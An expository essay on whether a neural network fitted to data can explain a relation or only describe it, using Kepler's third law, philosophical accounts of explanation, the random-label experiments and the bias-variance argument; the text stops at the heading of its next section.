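# Whether a fitted neural network can explain a relation or only describe it, and what that means for science

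## What a fitted network is, and what explaining adds to describing

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Scientists adjust the parameters until the function's outputs match a set of data, then use the fitted network to predict cases nobody has measured, such as the folded shape of a protein, next week's weather, or the period of an orbit. The predictions are often very accurate, but a researcher who knows every parameter may still be unable to say why the relation between inputs and outputs holds. Philosophers of science and machine-learning researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think a fitted network only describes its data, some think description this good is all science needs, and others think a network can help explain the world, though they differ on the conditions.

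An old example illustrates the whole dispute. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published a rule relating the size of a planet's orbit to the time the planet takes to complete it. He had fitted the rule to observations, and it matched them very well. Later in the century Isaac Newton derived the same rule from a theory of gravity.

### How fitting works

In *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Halverson (2026) defines a neural network for physics students simply as a function φ(x) that depends on parameters θ. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. Without this curve, the network would reduce to a straight-line formula.

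Fitting, or training, requires a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is the sum of the squared differences between the function's outputs and the recorded values. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For example, the function T = a^θ has one parameter, θ, and relates the size of an orbit, a, in astronomical units (the Earth's distance from the Sun is 1) to its period, T, in years. Mars has an a of 1.524, so if θ starts at 1, the function gives a period of 1.524 years. The observed period is 1.881 years, so the squared error is 0.127. At this point the error falls at a rate of 0.46 per unit increase in θ, so a step size of 0.1 raises θ by 0.1 × 0.46, to 1.046. After many such steps, θ settles at 1.5.

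A computer fits a network the same way, but it starts from random values and adjusts thousands or billions of parameters at once. Halverson points out that different random draws of the parameters give different functions, so no single function has special standing.

A low training loss proves little by itself, because a function with enough parameters can reproduce its training data, including the noise, and fail on other data. Practitioners therefore set part of the data aside, fit the network to the rest, and measure the error on the held-out part. Large networks often do well on this test even when they have more parameters than data points, although statistical theory long suggested that such models would do badly. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, describes the modern view that held-out error peaks where the number of parameters equals the number of training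 points and then falls as more parameters are added.

### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

Networks can fit so many different relations partly because of a theorem. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that a network with one layer of hidden units (units between input and output) can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function on a closed box of inputs. More exactly, let f be a continuous function on the n-dimensional unit cube, let σ be any continuous curve that levels off at 0 on one side and 1 on the other, and choose a tolerance ε > 0. Then there is a finite sum

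G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_N σ(y_N·x + θ_N)

with |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x of the cube. Cybenko argued indirectly, by supposing that some continuous function lies out of reach and deriving a contradiction. Halverson gives a more visual reason. Steepen one unit's curve and it approaches a step. Subtract one step from another and a bump remains. Scale the bumps, set them side by side, and they trace out whatever curve is wanted.

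Cybenko's theorem puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. It shows that good parameters exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, "A universal approximation theorem is not a training theorem." Later results fill in some of the detail about size. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) credits Barron with error bounds for a restricted class of functions, and Montúfar with showing that the expressive power of networks grows exponentially with their depth. The theorem also compares G with f at every point of the cube, while a scientist knows f only at the measured points, and it guarantees nothing outside the cube.

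A network that fits its data closely can still be badly wrong outside their range. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network on the sine curve between −π and π. Its error was 0.3% there but 155.9% between π and 3π, where its output levelled off while the sine kept oscillating. An identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs, in place of x, had an error of 0.3% in both regions, but those inputs had more or less given it the answer in advance. The data in the training interval did not determine how the curve continues. A polynomial of degree nine stays within about 1% of the sine throughout that interval and then diverges sharply, and the data can rule it out only if the measurements are precise enough to detect the small discrepancy. Where the data allow several continuations, the one a system produces depends on its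 inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to learn.

Held-out testing does not fix this, because the held-out points usually come from the same window. Aguilar and colleagues prove a version of the claim. Suppose two candidate processes differ within the window by a typical amount ε, and an observer has n measurements with noise of size σ. Then no test on those measurements, including cross-validation, can identify both candidates with a probability above Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If √n·ε is a tenth of σ, the bound is 52%, barely better than chance. The bound is less restrictive when the noise is low, but cross-validation can still choose the wrong form. In 300 low-noise trials with the sine curve, it picked the periodic form 81.3% of the time and a polynomial otherwise. Validation on a narrow strip just outside the training window picked the periodic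 form every time.

### Describing, predicting, explaining

A field guide can accurately describe how a species of bird looks without explaining how the species came to look that way. The example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. Most philosophers of explanation accept this contrast between describing and explaining, though they disagree about where to draw the line. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) treats a description as an account of the course a phenomenon takes within an observed regime, and an explanation as an account of why it must take that course. An explanation therefore also covers what would change if conditions were different.

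A description can predict new observations without explaining them. In *Towards a common theory of explanation for artificial and biological intelligence*, Thompson cites the Balmer formula, which Johann Balmer found in 1885 by trial and error from the four visible lines in the spectrum of hydrogen. It gives their wavelengths as 364.5 nanometres times n²/(n² − 4), for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6. With larger values of n, the formula successfully extrapolated beyond these data, predicting lines outside the visible range that physicists then found. But nothing in the formula explains the squares or the 4. Niels Bohr's model of the atom supplied a reason in 1913. An electron emits this light when it drops to the second energy level, and the 4 is the square of that level's number.

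A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not cause it, since a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Thompson uses this standard example to argue that accurate prediction is not itself explanation, but still defends description, because nobody can explain a phenomenon before knowing that it exists. Mislabelling a description as an explanation does harm because researchers who believe they already have an explanation stop looking for one.

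Understanding differs from explanation in that a person has it only when they grasp an explanation well enough to reason with it, although *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that a machine could have understanding too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) takes the common position that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding.

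### Four accounts of explanation

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to derive it from laws. Their deductive-nomological model requires a statement of the event to follow logically from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the derivation needs. On this model, we explain the future position of Mars by deriving it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the Sun, and the planet's present position and velocity.

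A fitted network meets part of this standard, because running it derives an output from inputs and parameters. Whether the function expresses a law remains open. Hempel contrasted the generalization that gases expand when heated at constant pressure with the generalization that every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald. Both may be true, but the second doesn't explain why any member was bald. A network fitted to data on that board would still pass any held-out test on members of the same board. Hempel never found a satisfactory criterion for telling laws from accidents, and no later proposal has won general acceptance.

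Hempel and Oppenheim's model also has a famous counterexample. Anyone can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines. With the sun at 30 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of 17.3 metres. Anyone can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length in the same way. Both derivations meet the model's conditions, but only the first explains anything, because the pole causes the shadow. A network that computes heights from shadows can have just as low a loss as one that computes shadows from heights, so the loss doesn't show which is the cause.

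The philosopher James Woodward builds that direction into his definition of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets out this interventionist account, on which C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E. An intervention sets C from outside and affects E only through C, if at all. Lengthening the pole lengthens its shadow, but painting a longer shadow on the ground doesn't change the pole. An explanation consists of a generalization that holds under interventions, together with the actual starting conditions, and it must let us answer what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. The generalization need not hold everywhere. The law that a spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch fails once the spring breaks, but it still explains the spring's behavior within the range where it holds.

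To explain a relation, a fitted function would thus have to give the right output when somebody sets the input, as well as when somebody observes it. Good performance on held-out observations does not show that it would do so when the input is set. But Woodward's conditions concern inputs and outputs, and do not require that anyone be able to follow the steps in between, so being unreadable does not disqualify a network.

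Carl Craver and the other "new mechanists" hold that a scientist explains a phenomenon by describing the organized parts and activities that produce it. A randomized trial can establish that a drug causes recovery while leaving its mechanism unknown. Craver calls even Hodgkin and Huxley's celebrated model of the nerve impulse a "mechanism sketch", because it gives a role to the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane without specifying the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. This standard is hard for a fitted network to meet. Its internal steps would have to correspond to parts and activities in the phenomenon the data are about, and matching outputs are poor evidence that they do. Critics such as Robert Batterman and Collin Rice reply that leaving out detail sometimes improves an explanation, but even if they are right, scientists still have to know which details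 they can leave out.

Philip Kitcher argued that science explains by unification, which means deriving descriptions of many phenomena from a few patterns of argument used repeatedly, as Newton did with falling bodies and planets. The fewer the patterns and the more conclusions they yield, the better. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that they restrict which arguments count as instances of them. "Fit a network to it" is a single pattern that covers nearly every phenomenon, but by the universal approximation theorem it would have covered nearly any other set of phenomena just as well, so it is hardly stringent. A particular network with its parameters fixed is highly stringent, but it typically covers a single data set. To do well by Kitcher's standard, one fitted function, or one recurring piece of it, would have to apply to phenomena that had seemed unrelated.

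The unification account also doesn't capture the direction of explanation. Newton's equations work equally well backwards in time, so deriving today's planetary positions from next year's uses the same patterns as deriving next year's from today's, but hardly anyone would call the backward derivation an explanation. Posner and colleagues note that no consensus has emerged on a single account of explanation. The same network could therefore count as explanatory under Woodward's account but not under Craver's.

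### Kepler's rule and the mass of the star

Kepler's third law, in years and astronomical units, is T² = a³. *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a program that found this relation without help. Given the periods (T) and orbit sizes (a) of 13 planets and dwarf planets, it returned formulas equivalent to T²/a³ ≈ 1. The paper says the law holds "for bodies orbiting the same central mass". The program's formula omits this condition, which the data could not have revealed because all 13 bodies orbit the Sun.

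Newton's theory puts the qualification into the equation. Take a planet of mass m on a circular orbit of radius R around a much heavier star of mass M. Gravity pulls the planet with a force GMm/R², where G is the gravitational constant. Holding a body on a circle at speed v takes a force mv²/R, and the planet covers the circumference 2πR in a time T, so v = 2πR/T. Setting the two forces equal and rearranging gives

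T² = 4π²R³/(GM).

The planet's mass cancels out, leaving only the star's. If we measure time in years, distance in astronomical units and mass in solar masses, the constants reduce to 1 and the law becomes T² = a³/M. *Networked Observatory for Virtual Astronomy (NOVA)* (2025), a teaching project, has students check this law and then use it to calculate a star's mass from its planet's orbit, which they couldn't do with Kepler's version.

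For a hypothetical planet one astronomical unit from a star of two solar masses, the fitted rule gives a period of 1 year. The theory gives √(1/2), or about 0.71 years, so the rule is 41% too high. No test on bodies orbiting the Sun could have revealed this error. A rule fitted without Uranus still predicts Uranus's period very accurately, and adding asteroids and comets changes nothing. The star's mass, M, equals 1 in every row of the data, so T = √(a³), T = √(a³/M) and T = √(a³·M) all fit identically, but they give 1, 0.71 and 1.41 years for the hypothetical planet.

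Giving a network the star's mass as an extra input would not help if the mass never varies. An input that is always 1 acts on each unit exactly as the unit's added constant does, and plain gradient descent changes that input's weight and the constant by the same amount at every step. The network's output for M = 2 would then depend on the random numbers it started with.

So T² = a³ holds only if the star has the mass of the Sun, and the rule doesn't include that condition. The theory includes the star's mass as a variable. It also shows how accurate the usual simplification of ignoring the planet's mass is. *Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems* (2025) states the law with both masses, which in these units is T² = a³/(M + m). Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the correction to its twelve-year period is about two days. The same paper lists five axioms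 from which the law follows, including the formula for gravitational force. The derivation fails without that formula, so the formula is what Hempel and Oppenheim meant by a premise the derivation needs.

With data on planets of many different stars, rather than the solar system alone, a fit can find the dependence on mass without any theory, provided it uses the right kind of function. Aguilar and colleagues used NASA's archive of planets around other stars, fitting to 1,881 planets with orbits smaller than half an astronomical unit and testing on 481 with larger orbits. A network that received orbit size and stellar mass had an error of 6.9% inside the training range and 79.0% outside it. A straight-line fit to the logarithms of the same quantities had an error of 3.8% outside the range, and recovered exponents of 1.493 for orbit size and −0.493 for mass, close to the theoretical values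 of 1.5 and −0.5. Astronomers commonly use Kepler's law to calculate the orbit sizes in such catalogues from the period and the star's mass, so the result is a better test of the fitting method than of the law. Taking logarithms was not enough by itself, since a network that received them still had an error of 60.9% outside the range.

The logarithmic fit now includes the star's mass, which on Woodward's account brings it a good way towards being an explanation. Even Kepler's own rule is somewhat explanatory on that account, since it correctly implies that the Earth would take 8 years to orbit the Sun if something moved it out to 4 astronomical units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such cases as differences of depth. Galileo's law, that a falling body's speed grows in proportion to time, explains a fall less deeply than Newton's gravitation does, because only with Newton's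 law can one work out how the fall would differ on a planet of another mass or far above the ground. Adding M deepens the fit in the same way, but the fit still doesn't explain why the exponent of the mass is −0.5. In the derivation, the exponent is −0.5 because the pull is proportional to M and falls off as the square of the distance. If the pull fell off as the cube, T² would be proportional to a⁴/M, a result that no table of actual periods contains, however many stars it covers.

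### Explaining a network and explaining with one

A rule can be easy to follow and still leave the world unexplained. Kepler's rule only requires cubing a number and taking the square root, yet it leaves out the mass of the star. That omission has nothing to do with opacity, the condition of a model whose steps from input to output people cannot follow even when they know every parameter. People who complain that networks are black boxes often treat two requests as one, the first to know how the network gets from its input to its output and the second to know why the world behaves as it does.

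Suppose engineers train a network to forecast storms from barometer readings, then examine it and find a unit that becomes active whenever the reading falls quickly. They have explained the forecast but not the storm, which they might now misunderstand. If someone forces the needle down by hand on a fine day, the network will forecast a storm, and the engineers will be able to explain this wrong forecast too.

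Mechanistic interpretability, the field that takes trained networks apart to find out what they compute, supplies answers of the engineers' kind. Posner and colleagues, who would like it to supply more, say that such research interprets "the *model*, not the *world*". They cite work on Geneformer and scGPT, networks trained on the gene activity of single cells. Researchers who examined which genes these networks relate to one another found circuits that followed statistical co-expression, meaning which genes tend to be active together, and not the causal pathways by which genes regulate each other. As an explanation of the networks the finding stands. Anyone who read it as a map of gene regulation would be making the barometer mistake. (Posner and colleagues also mention a network that predicted planetary orbits accurately without having Newton's mechanics inside it.)

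Researchers can still learn about the world by studying the inside of a network. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers can describe a network's mechanisms precisely enough to draw testable hypotheses about things outside the network. They then have to test those hypotheses outside the network too. For a circuit in Geneformer, they would go back to the cells, switch a gene off, and see whether the other genes respond.

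## The view that a fitted network only describes

In 1939 Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of modern statistical testing, distinguished "explanatory models" from "interpolatory formulae", which only fit the data. The case that a fitted network only describes its data starts from this distinction. It also includes arguments about flexibility and prediction error, both of which would apply even to a network that people could read line by line.

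### Formulas that fit and models that explain

Lehmann (1990), in *Model Specification*, traces the distinction between interpolatory formulas and explanatory models through Neyman, George Box and others. To get an interpolatory formula, a statistician takes a flexible family of curves, chosen for convenience, and picks the one that fits the data best. Neyman's example was Karl Pearson's family of curves, which has four adjustable numbers and can match histograms of very different shapes. An explanatory model is an attempt to capture the mechanism that produced the data.

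Neyman's favourite explanatory model was Mendelian inheritance. Suppose a pea plant carries one gene copy for yellow seeds and one for green, and passes on one of the two at random. If two such plants cross, 25% of the offspring receive two green copies, the only combination that produces green seeds. A curve fitted to the counts from these crosses would also give 25%. But the mechanism also implies that crossing one of these plants with a green-seeded plant gives 50% green-seeded offspring, which nobody could work out from the first counts alone.

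Box called the two kinds of model empirical and mechanistic. David Cox contrasted "substantive" models with empirical ones. Lehmann (2012), in *Foundational Issues in Statistics*, also calls empirical models "off-the-shelf" and grants that they do well at limited tasks such as forecasting elections or school enrolments. The danger is that once a model has entered the literature, people tend to forget its shaky origin and limited purpose.

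Empirical and explanatory models also need different tests. In a passage that Spanos (2006) quotes in *Where do statistical models come from?*, Lehmann notes that an empirical model only has to fit well or pass cross-validation, and that many different models could do so. Ideally only one explanatory model is right at a given level of detail. To check it, a scientist has to compare its parts with the corresponding parts of the real situation.

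Neyman knew that a good fit does not show which mechanism produced the data. The mathematician George Pólya had found, in Neyman's words, that "two radically different stochastic mechanisms can produce identical distributions". Accident records give a simple example. Suppose every worker in a factory has a 1/2 chance of an accident in the first year. An accident makes the worker nervous and raises the chance of one in the second year to 2/3, while a year without an accident lowers it to 1/3. Then 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 of the workers have accidents in both years, 1/3 have none, and 1/3 have an accident in only one year.

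In a second factory, accidents have no effect on anyone's later chances, but some workers are clumsier than others. Each worker has a fixed yearly chance p of an accident, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The averages of p² and (1 − p)² over that range are both 1/3, so again a third of the workers have two accidents and a third have none. The two factories produce the same records, down to the order of the accidents. A network trained on either set would correctly give anyone who had an accident in the first year a 2/3 chance of another. But a manager couldn't use it to find out whether calming people's nerves after an accident would prevent the next one.

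By Lehmann's criteria, a standard fitted network is the same kind of model as Pearson's curves. Engineers use much the same layers of weighted sums for galaxies as for crop yields. They fit the parameters to data and check the result on held-out data, which takes little knowledge of galaxies or crops. The most visible difference is that a network has millions or billions of adjustable parameters, where Pearson's curves had four.

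Cox suggested a rough check for explanatory models, which Spanos also quotes: if an investigator cannot use a model to simulate artificial data, a process like it could hardly have generated the real data. Networks that generate images of cats pass this check easily, although cats do not come about through layers of weighted sums. So the check can rule a model out, but passing it doesn't make a model explanatory.

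The mechanist philosopher of science Carl Craver makes a similar distinction between phenomenal models, which capture reliable relations between inputs and outputs, and explanatory ones. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) applies this distinction to language models, using a condition that Craver later proposed with David Kaplan. Under this condition, a model explains only if its variables correspond to components of the real mechanism and the dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among those components. Neural networks could in principle meet this condition. Researchers have matched activity in successive layers of some image-recognition networks to recordings from successive stages of the brain's visual pathway, so these networks at least have parts that could correspond to components of a real mechanism. For most networks used in science,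 nobody has proposed such a correspondence.

Lehmann's classification depends on how people arrived at a function and what they know about it, so a function can change sides without changing at all. Spanos treats Kepler's first law, that planets move on ellipses, as a regression. With r for the distance of Mars from the Sun and θ for its angle from the point of closest approach, a fit to 28 of Kepler's own data points gives

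1/r = 0.662 + 0.0613 cos θ.

Newton's theory later gave these two numbers physical meanings. The first depends on the Sun's mass, the strength of gravity, and how fast the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out area. The sum of the two is 1 divided by the planet's closest distance to the Sun, where that distance is 1.38 astronomical units. Lehmann cites Kepler as evidence that science often develops a descriptive model on the way to an explanatory one.

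It is harder to see how a network could be promoted like this, because it has no short list of coefficients to interpret. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves every output unchanged. A layer of 100 units therefore has about 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent arrangements, and a weight's place in the list means nothing. Any meaning would have to come from what the units do together. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* gives a reason to think that some networks do have such meaning, because networks trained only on protein sequences acquire representations of the proteins' structure and function. This complicates a simple split between prediction and theory. Lehmann's criteria show that nobody put an explanation into the network, but not whether training produced something a scientist could turn into one.

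### A family that fits everything

Defenders of the view argue that if a family of functions could have fitted any data, fitting the data at hand gives it little support as an explanation. This argument does not depend on where the model came from.

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a theory allows only one of a thousand outcomes, all equally likely if the theory is false. If that outcome occurs, the odds on the theory rise by a factor of a thousand. But a family of functions that can fit any outcome is certain to fit well whether or not it has anything to do with the phenomenon, so a good fit leaves the odds unchanged.

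The traditional example comes from astronomy. Ptolemy modelled each planet as moving around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moved around a larger one. In complex numbers, a point moving steadily around a circle of radius r is r·e^(iωt), where ω is its speed of rotation, and stacking circles means adding such terms. A circle of radius 1.5 plus a circle of radius 0.5 turning the other way at the same speed traces an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. With enough circles, the sum can come arbitrarily close to any closed path. In 2008 Santiago Ginnobili and Christián Carman published a set of epicycles that draws a cartoon character. *An unfeasability view of neural network learning* (2022) directly compares the flexibility of epicycles with the universal approximation theorems, which give networks the same kind of guarantee for a much wider range of functions.

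Astronomers probably did not pile epicycle on epicycle to rescue a failing theory, as the popular story claims. According to the encyclopedia article *Deferent and epicycle*, historians found no trace of several epicycles for each planet in medieval and Renaissance books on Ptolemaic astronomy. But the argument depends only on the mathematical fact that circles could have fitted any closed path, so their fitting the planets was no evidence that the planets move on circles. Lehmann compares the early astronomers' insistence on circles with modern statisticians' routine assumption of straight lines in regression.

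In psychology, Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, criticised the common practice of supporting a theory by adjusting its free parameters until it matched the data. They argued that readers need three facts that a good fit doesn't supply. The first is which results the theory could not have fitted, since a straight line can fit any two points. The second is how firmly the data rule out other values, because a theory that predicts 50% fits any result with an error bar from 0 to 100%. The third is whether any plausible result would have contradicted the theory. For example, a theory that predicts people forget more over a month than over a day will fit the data, but so will every other theory of memory.

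Psychologists have not agreed on how to measure flexibility. A 2015 proposal was to calculate the proportion of all possible data patterns that a model can predict. Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017), in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*, replied that this proportion is not a reliable guide. The choice of measure matters less for large networks because they come close to fitting everything, as an experiment showed.

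### Networks trained on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. One photograph of a cat might now be labeled "truck" and another "ship", so there was no longer any relation between pictures and labels to learn.

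The networks fitted even the random labels. A version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the training images with either set of labels. On new images, the copy trained on true labels was right 85.75% of the time, and the copy trained on random labels 9.78%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Fitting the random labels took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, a network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels. Networks could also fit images of pure noise.

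Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer can reproduce any labelling of n data points with d input values each, using only 2n + d parameters. They order the points along a direction in which no two fall at the same place, and give each point a hidden unit that switches on just before it. They then set the output weights in order, starting from the first point. Each unit is off for all earlier points, so its weight can give its own point the right value without changing theirs. For CIFAR10's 50,000 training images, each of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, this comes to 103,072 parameters, about a sixteenth of what Inception had.

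This construction shows only that suitable parameters exist, and the experiment adds evidence that ordinary training finds them. Before the experiment, one could hope that gradient descent reached only a small, well-behaved part of the family, so that a good fit would still be informative. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes that hope as false in a strong sense. One network, AlexNet, failed to fit the random labels when Zhang and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but Inception still fitted most of ImageNet's random labels with such penalties.

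A perfect fit to the training data is no evidence that a network has found a real relation, let alone the reason for it, because the Inception network fit its training data perfectly even when there was no relation to find.

### The reply from new data

The obvious reply is that scientists offer one trained function as the explanation, with its parameters fixed, rather than the whole family, and that function can fail. Pitt and Myung, writing about psychological models in 2002, argued that researchers should choose between models by how well they generalize to new data, and the random-label experiment supports this advice. CIFAR10 has 10,000 test images. Guessing would get about 1,000 of them right, give or take 30, while the network trained on true labels got about 8,575. Each image was a serious test of the fixed function, which passed overall, while the copy trained on random labels failed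 on the same images.

That answers the flexibility argument as far as prediction goes. The network trained on true labels describes a regularity that exists outside its training set, even though networks of the same family can also fit nonsense.

Success on held-out data is much weaker evidence of explanation than of accurate prediction. Balmer's formula also passed risky tests on new spectral lines, but it explained none of them. Relying on held-out success also means assuming that new cases come independently from the same probability distribution as the old ones, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. Within that distribution, the test supports the function's outputs, but many functions can share those outputs and differ everywhere else.

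A model can fit all the available data and still fail when conditions change. Suppose the crop yield in a valley is exactly twice the rainfall, and the records also include the river level, which in this valley always equals the rainfall in suitable units. A linear model that predicts yield as a weighted sum of rainfall and river level fits perfectly whenever the two weights add up to 2. Gradient descent starting from zero raises both weights equally until each is 1. The resulting model also fits every held-out record from the valley. But in another valley where yield is still twice the rainfall, with a rainfall of 1 and a dry river, the model predicts a yield of 1 when the true yield is 2.

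Gradient descent reached the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, 1² + 1² = 2, while the true relation has a sum of 2² + 0² = 4. Zhang and colleagues point out that training tends toward small weights in linear models generally. Many researchers suspect that a similar tendency explains why large networks generalize at all. One could go further and argue that training finds the simplest function that fits, and that the simplest function is probably the true one.

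Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this step lacks support. Classical learning theory has a theorem about simplicity, but it applies to a whole class of functions. If the class has limited capacity, meaning roughly that it cannot fit arbitrary labels, then with enough data every function in it probably has about the same error on new cases as on the training set. Networks that fit random labels do not meet that condition. The newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the single function that training selects, measured by its smoothness or the size of its weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects such a property with generalization. Simplicity of this kind also depends on how one writes the function. The curves y = sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but the class has infinite capacity, because on a well-chosen set of points, however large, some value of α makes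 the sign of the curve match any given pattern of pluses and minuses.

If no theorem shows that the simplest fit predicts well, there is even less reason to accept the stronger claim that it gives the true explanation. Anyone who believes that a network has found the real relation needs another kind of evidence.

### When the false model predicts better

The flexibility argument concerns how much a good fit proves. The statistician Shmueli (2010) raises a different issue in *To Explain or to Predict?*, arguing that the model that predicts best is often not the one a scientist should want as an explanation.

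Part of the reason is that explanatory research concerns things that nobody measures directly. A study of online shopping might test whether trust makes people buy, but its data are answers to a questionnaire. An explanatory researcher uses the answers to test a claim about trust, while a forecaster is concerned only with the answers themselves and can use any function that turns them into good forecasts.

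The other part is mathematical. Suppose a researcher fits a model to a sample and uses it to predict a new observation. The expected squared error splits into three terms:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance.

Noise is the scatter in the observations, which no model can remove. Bias is the gap between the truth and what the model would predict on average over many samples. Estimation variance measures how much the fitted model changes from one sample to another. Shmueli argues that someone who wants to explain should try to remove the bias, because bias means that the model misrepresents the world. Someone who wants to predict should minimize the total error, and may accept some bias in exchange for less variance.

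Suppose a researcher has ten observations of a quantity whose true mean is 0.1 and whose noise variance is 1. The correct approach is to treat the mean as unknown and estimate it by the sample average. This estimate has no bias and a variance of 1/10, so the expected squared prediction error is 1 + 0 + 0.1 = 1.10. If the researcher instead falsely assumes that the mean is zero, the bias of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the error, but there is no estimation variance because nothing is estimated. The expected squared error is then 1 + 0.01 + 0 = 1.01, so the false model predicts better than the correct one.

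If the quantity is the effect of a drug, the colleague forecasts better but is wrong about whether the drug does anything. Shmueli lists the conditions under which leaving real causes out of a regression improves its predictions: noisy data, small effects, causes that are strongly correlated with one another, and small samples. In one study Shmueli cites, Afshartous and de Leeuw found that a model that accounted for the grouping of their data, as theory required, predicted worse than one that ignored the grouping.

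The Netflix Prize is a larger case. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could improve its predictions of film ratings by 10%. A team that later shared the prize tried adding facts about each film, such as its actors and director. The team was confident that these facts explained some of the viewers' behavior, but adding them did not improve its best models at all. Blending many models did improve the predictions. Anyone who wanted to explain taste in films would still have to include the actors and directors.

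The worked example may tell us little about neural networks. Shmueli classes them with the methods that suit prediction and not explanation, because they can capture complicated associations but shed no light on the causes. In the example, though, the false model predicts better only because data are scarce. At 100 observations the two models tie at 1.01, and at 1,000 the correct one does better, with 1.001 against 1.010. Shmueli quotes the statisticians Konishi and Kitagawa, who accept that the gap between finding the true structure and predicting well may disappear when data are unlimited or free of noise. Some networks are trained on data sets not far from that ideal. The false model is also simpler than the true one, whereas people usually complain that networks are too complicated.

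More data would not remove the other differences that Shmueli describes. However many measurements we took, a flagpole's shadow would not explain its height. The error formula shows that we cannot tell which of two models is truer from which one predicts better. It does not show that a good predictor explains nothing, and Shmueli does not claim that it does. Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions, with every model having some amount of each. Darwin's theory of evolution explains a great deal, although nobody can test its predictive accuracy in the usual way, and Ptolemy's astronomy guided ships for centuries despite its mistaken account of the heavens. A network could in principle do well on both dimensions, but its forecasts would be evidence only of its predictive accuracy.

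### Approximation and explanation in 2026

The argument has continued even as networks have become much better. In 1991, Michael McCloskey denied that networks are theories of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a similar complaint about Centaur, a language model that researchers adapted to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The paper calls Centaur "non-mechanistic and atheoretic". On this view, a good theory also provides quick ways to work out consequences, suggests new experiments, and offers a basis for deciding how to intervene.

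Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues, a group made up mostly of geophysicists, give the most sweeping recent version of this view in *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026). They write that "Approximation does not entail explanation, and interpolation does not constitute inference." Their argument is based on the most common type of network, whose units use ReLU, a function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into many regions with flat sides, and within each region its output is given by a linear formula. They conclude that the network learns no law and finds no causes, and only lays flat pieces side by side. They limit the claim to networks in their standard use as scientific predictors, and leave open what artificial systems could do in principle.

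A ReLU network does consist of flat pieces, but it can still express a law of physics. Hooke's law gives the force from a spring stretched by x as −kx. Two ReLU units reproduce this exactly, since −k·ReLU(x) + k·ReLU(−x) equals −kx for every x. Whether a function expresses a law depends on how it relates to the world, not on the shape of its pieces.

Le Mouël and colleagues also ran an experiment on a simulated damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring with some friction, driven by a regular outside force. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information forward from one time step to the next, on the oscillator's displacement between times 0 and 40. With about 5% noise in the data, the network followed the motion closely. At time 40 they changed the strength and frequency of the outside force but not the equation of motion. From then on, the network used its own earlier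 predictions as input, and its output drifted from the true motion in both timing and size. They take this to show that the network had learned the pattern of one regime and not the mechanism that stays the same across regimes.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network may not have received the outside force as an input. Displacement is the only quantity the paper lists as measured, and nothing in its description indicates that the force was supplied. If it wasn't, no forecaster could have succeeded. For example, suppose a unit mass on a spring of stiffness 1 with damping 0.2 is driven by a force of strength 1 and frequency 0.5. It swings with an amplitude of 1.32. When the force changes to strength 2 and frequency 1.5, the amplitude settles at 1.56 and the frequency of the motion triples. A physicist who had the exact equation but didn't know the force had changed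 would also be wrong, because they would still predict an amplitude of 1.32 at the old frequency.

A fair version of the test would give the force to both the network and the physicist, and would train the network on several forces before testing it on a new one. The exoplanet test by Aguilar and colleagues is closer to a fair one, because their network received the relevant inputs. It still failed on larger orbits. But the straight-line fit that beat it there is as much an off-the-shelf formula as anything in Pearson's family. Failure outside the training range is therefore a poor test of whether a model only describes, because some models that only describe extrapolate very well.

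## The view that good description is all science needs

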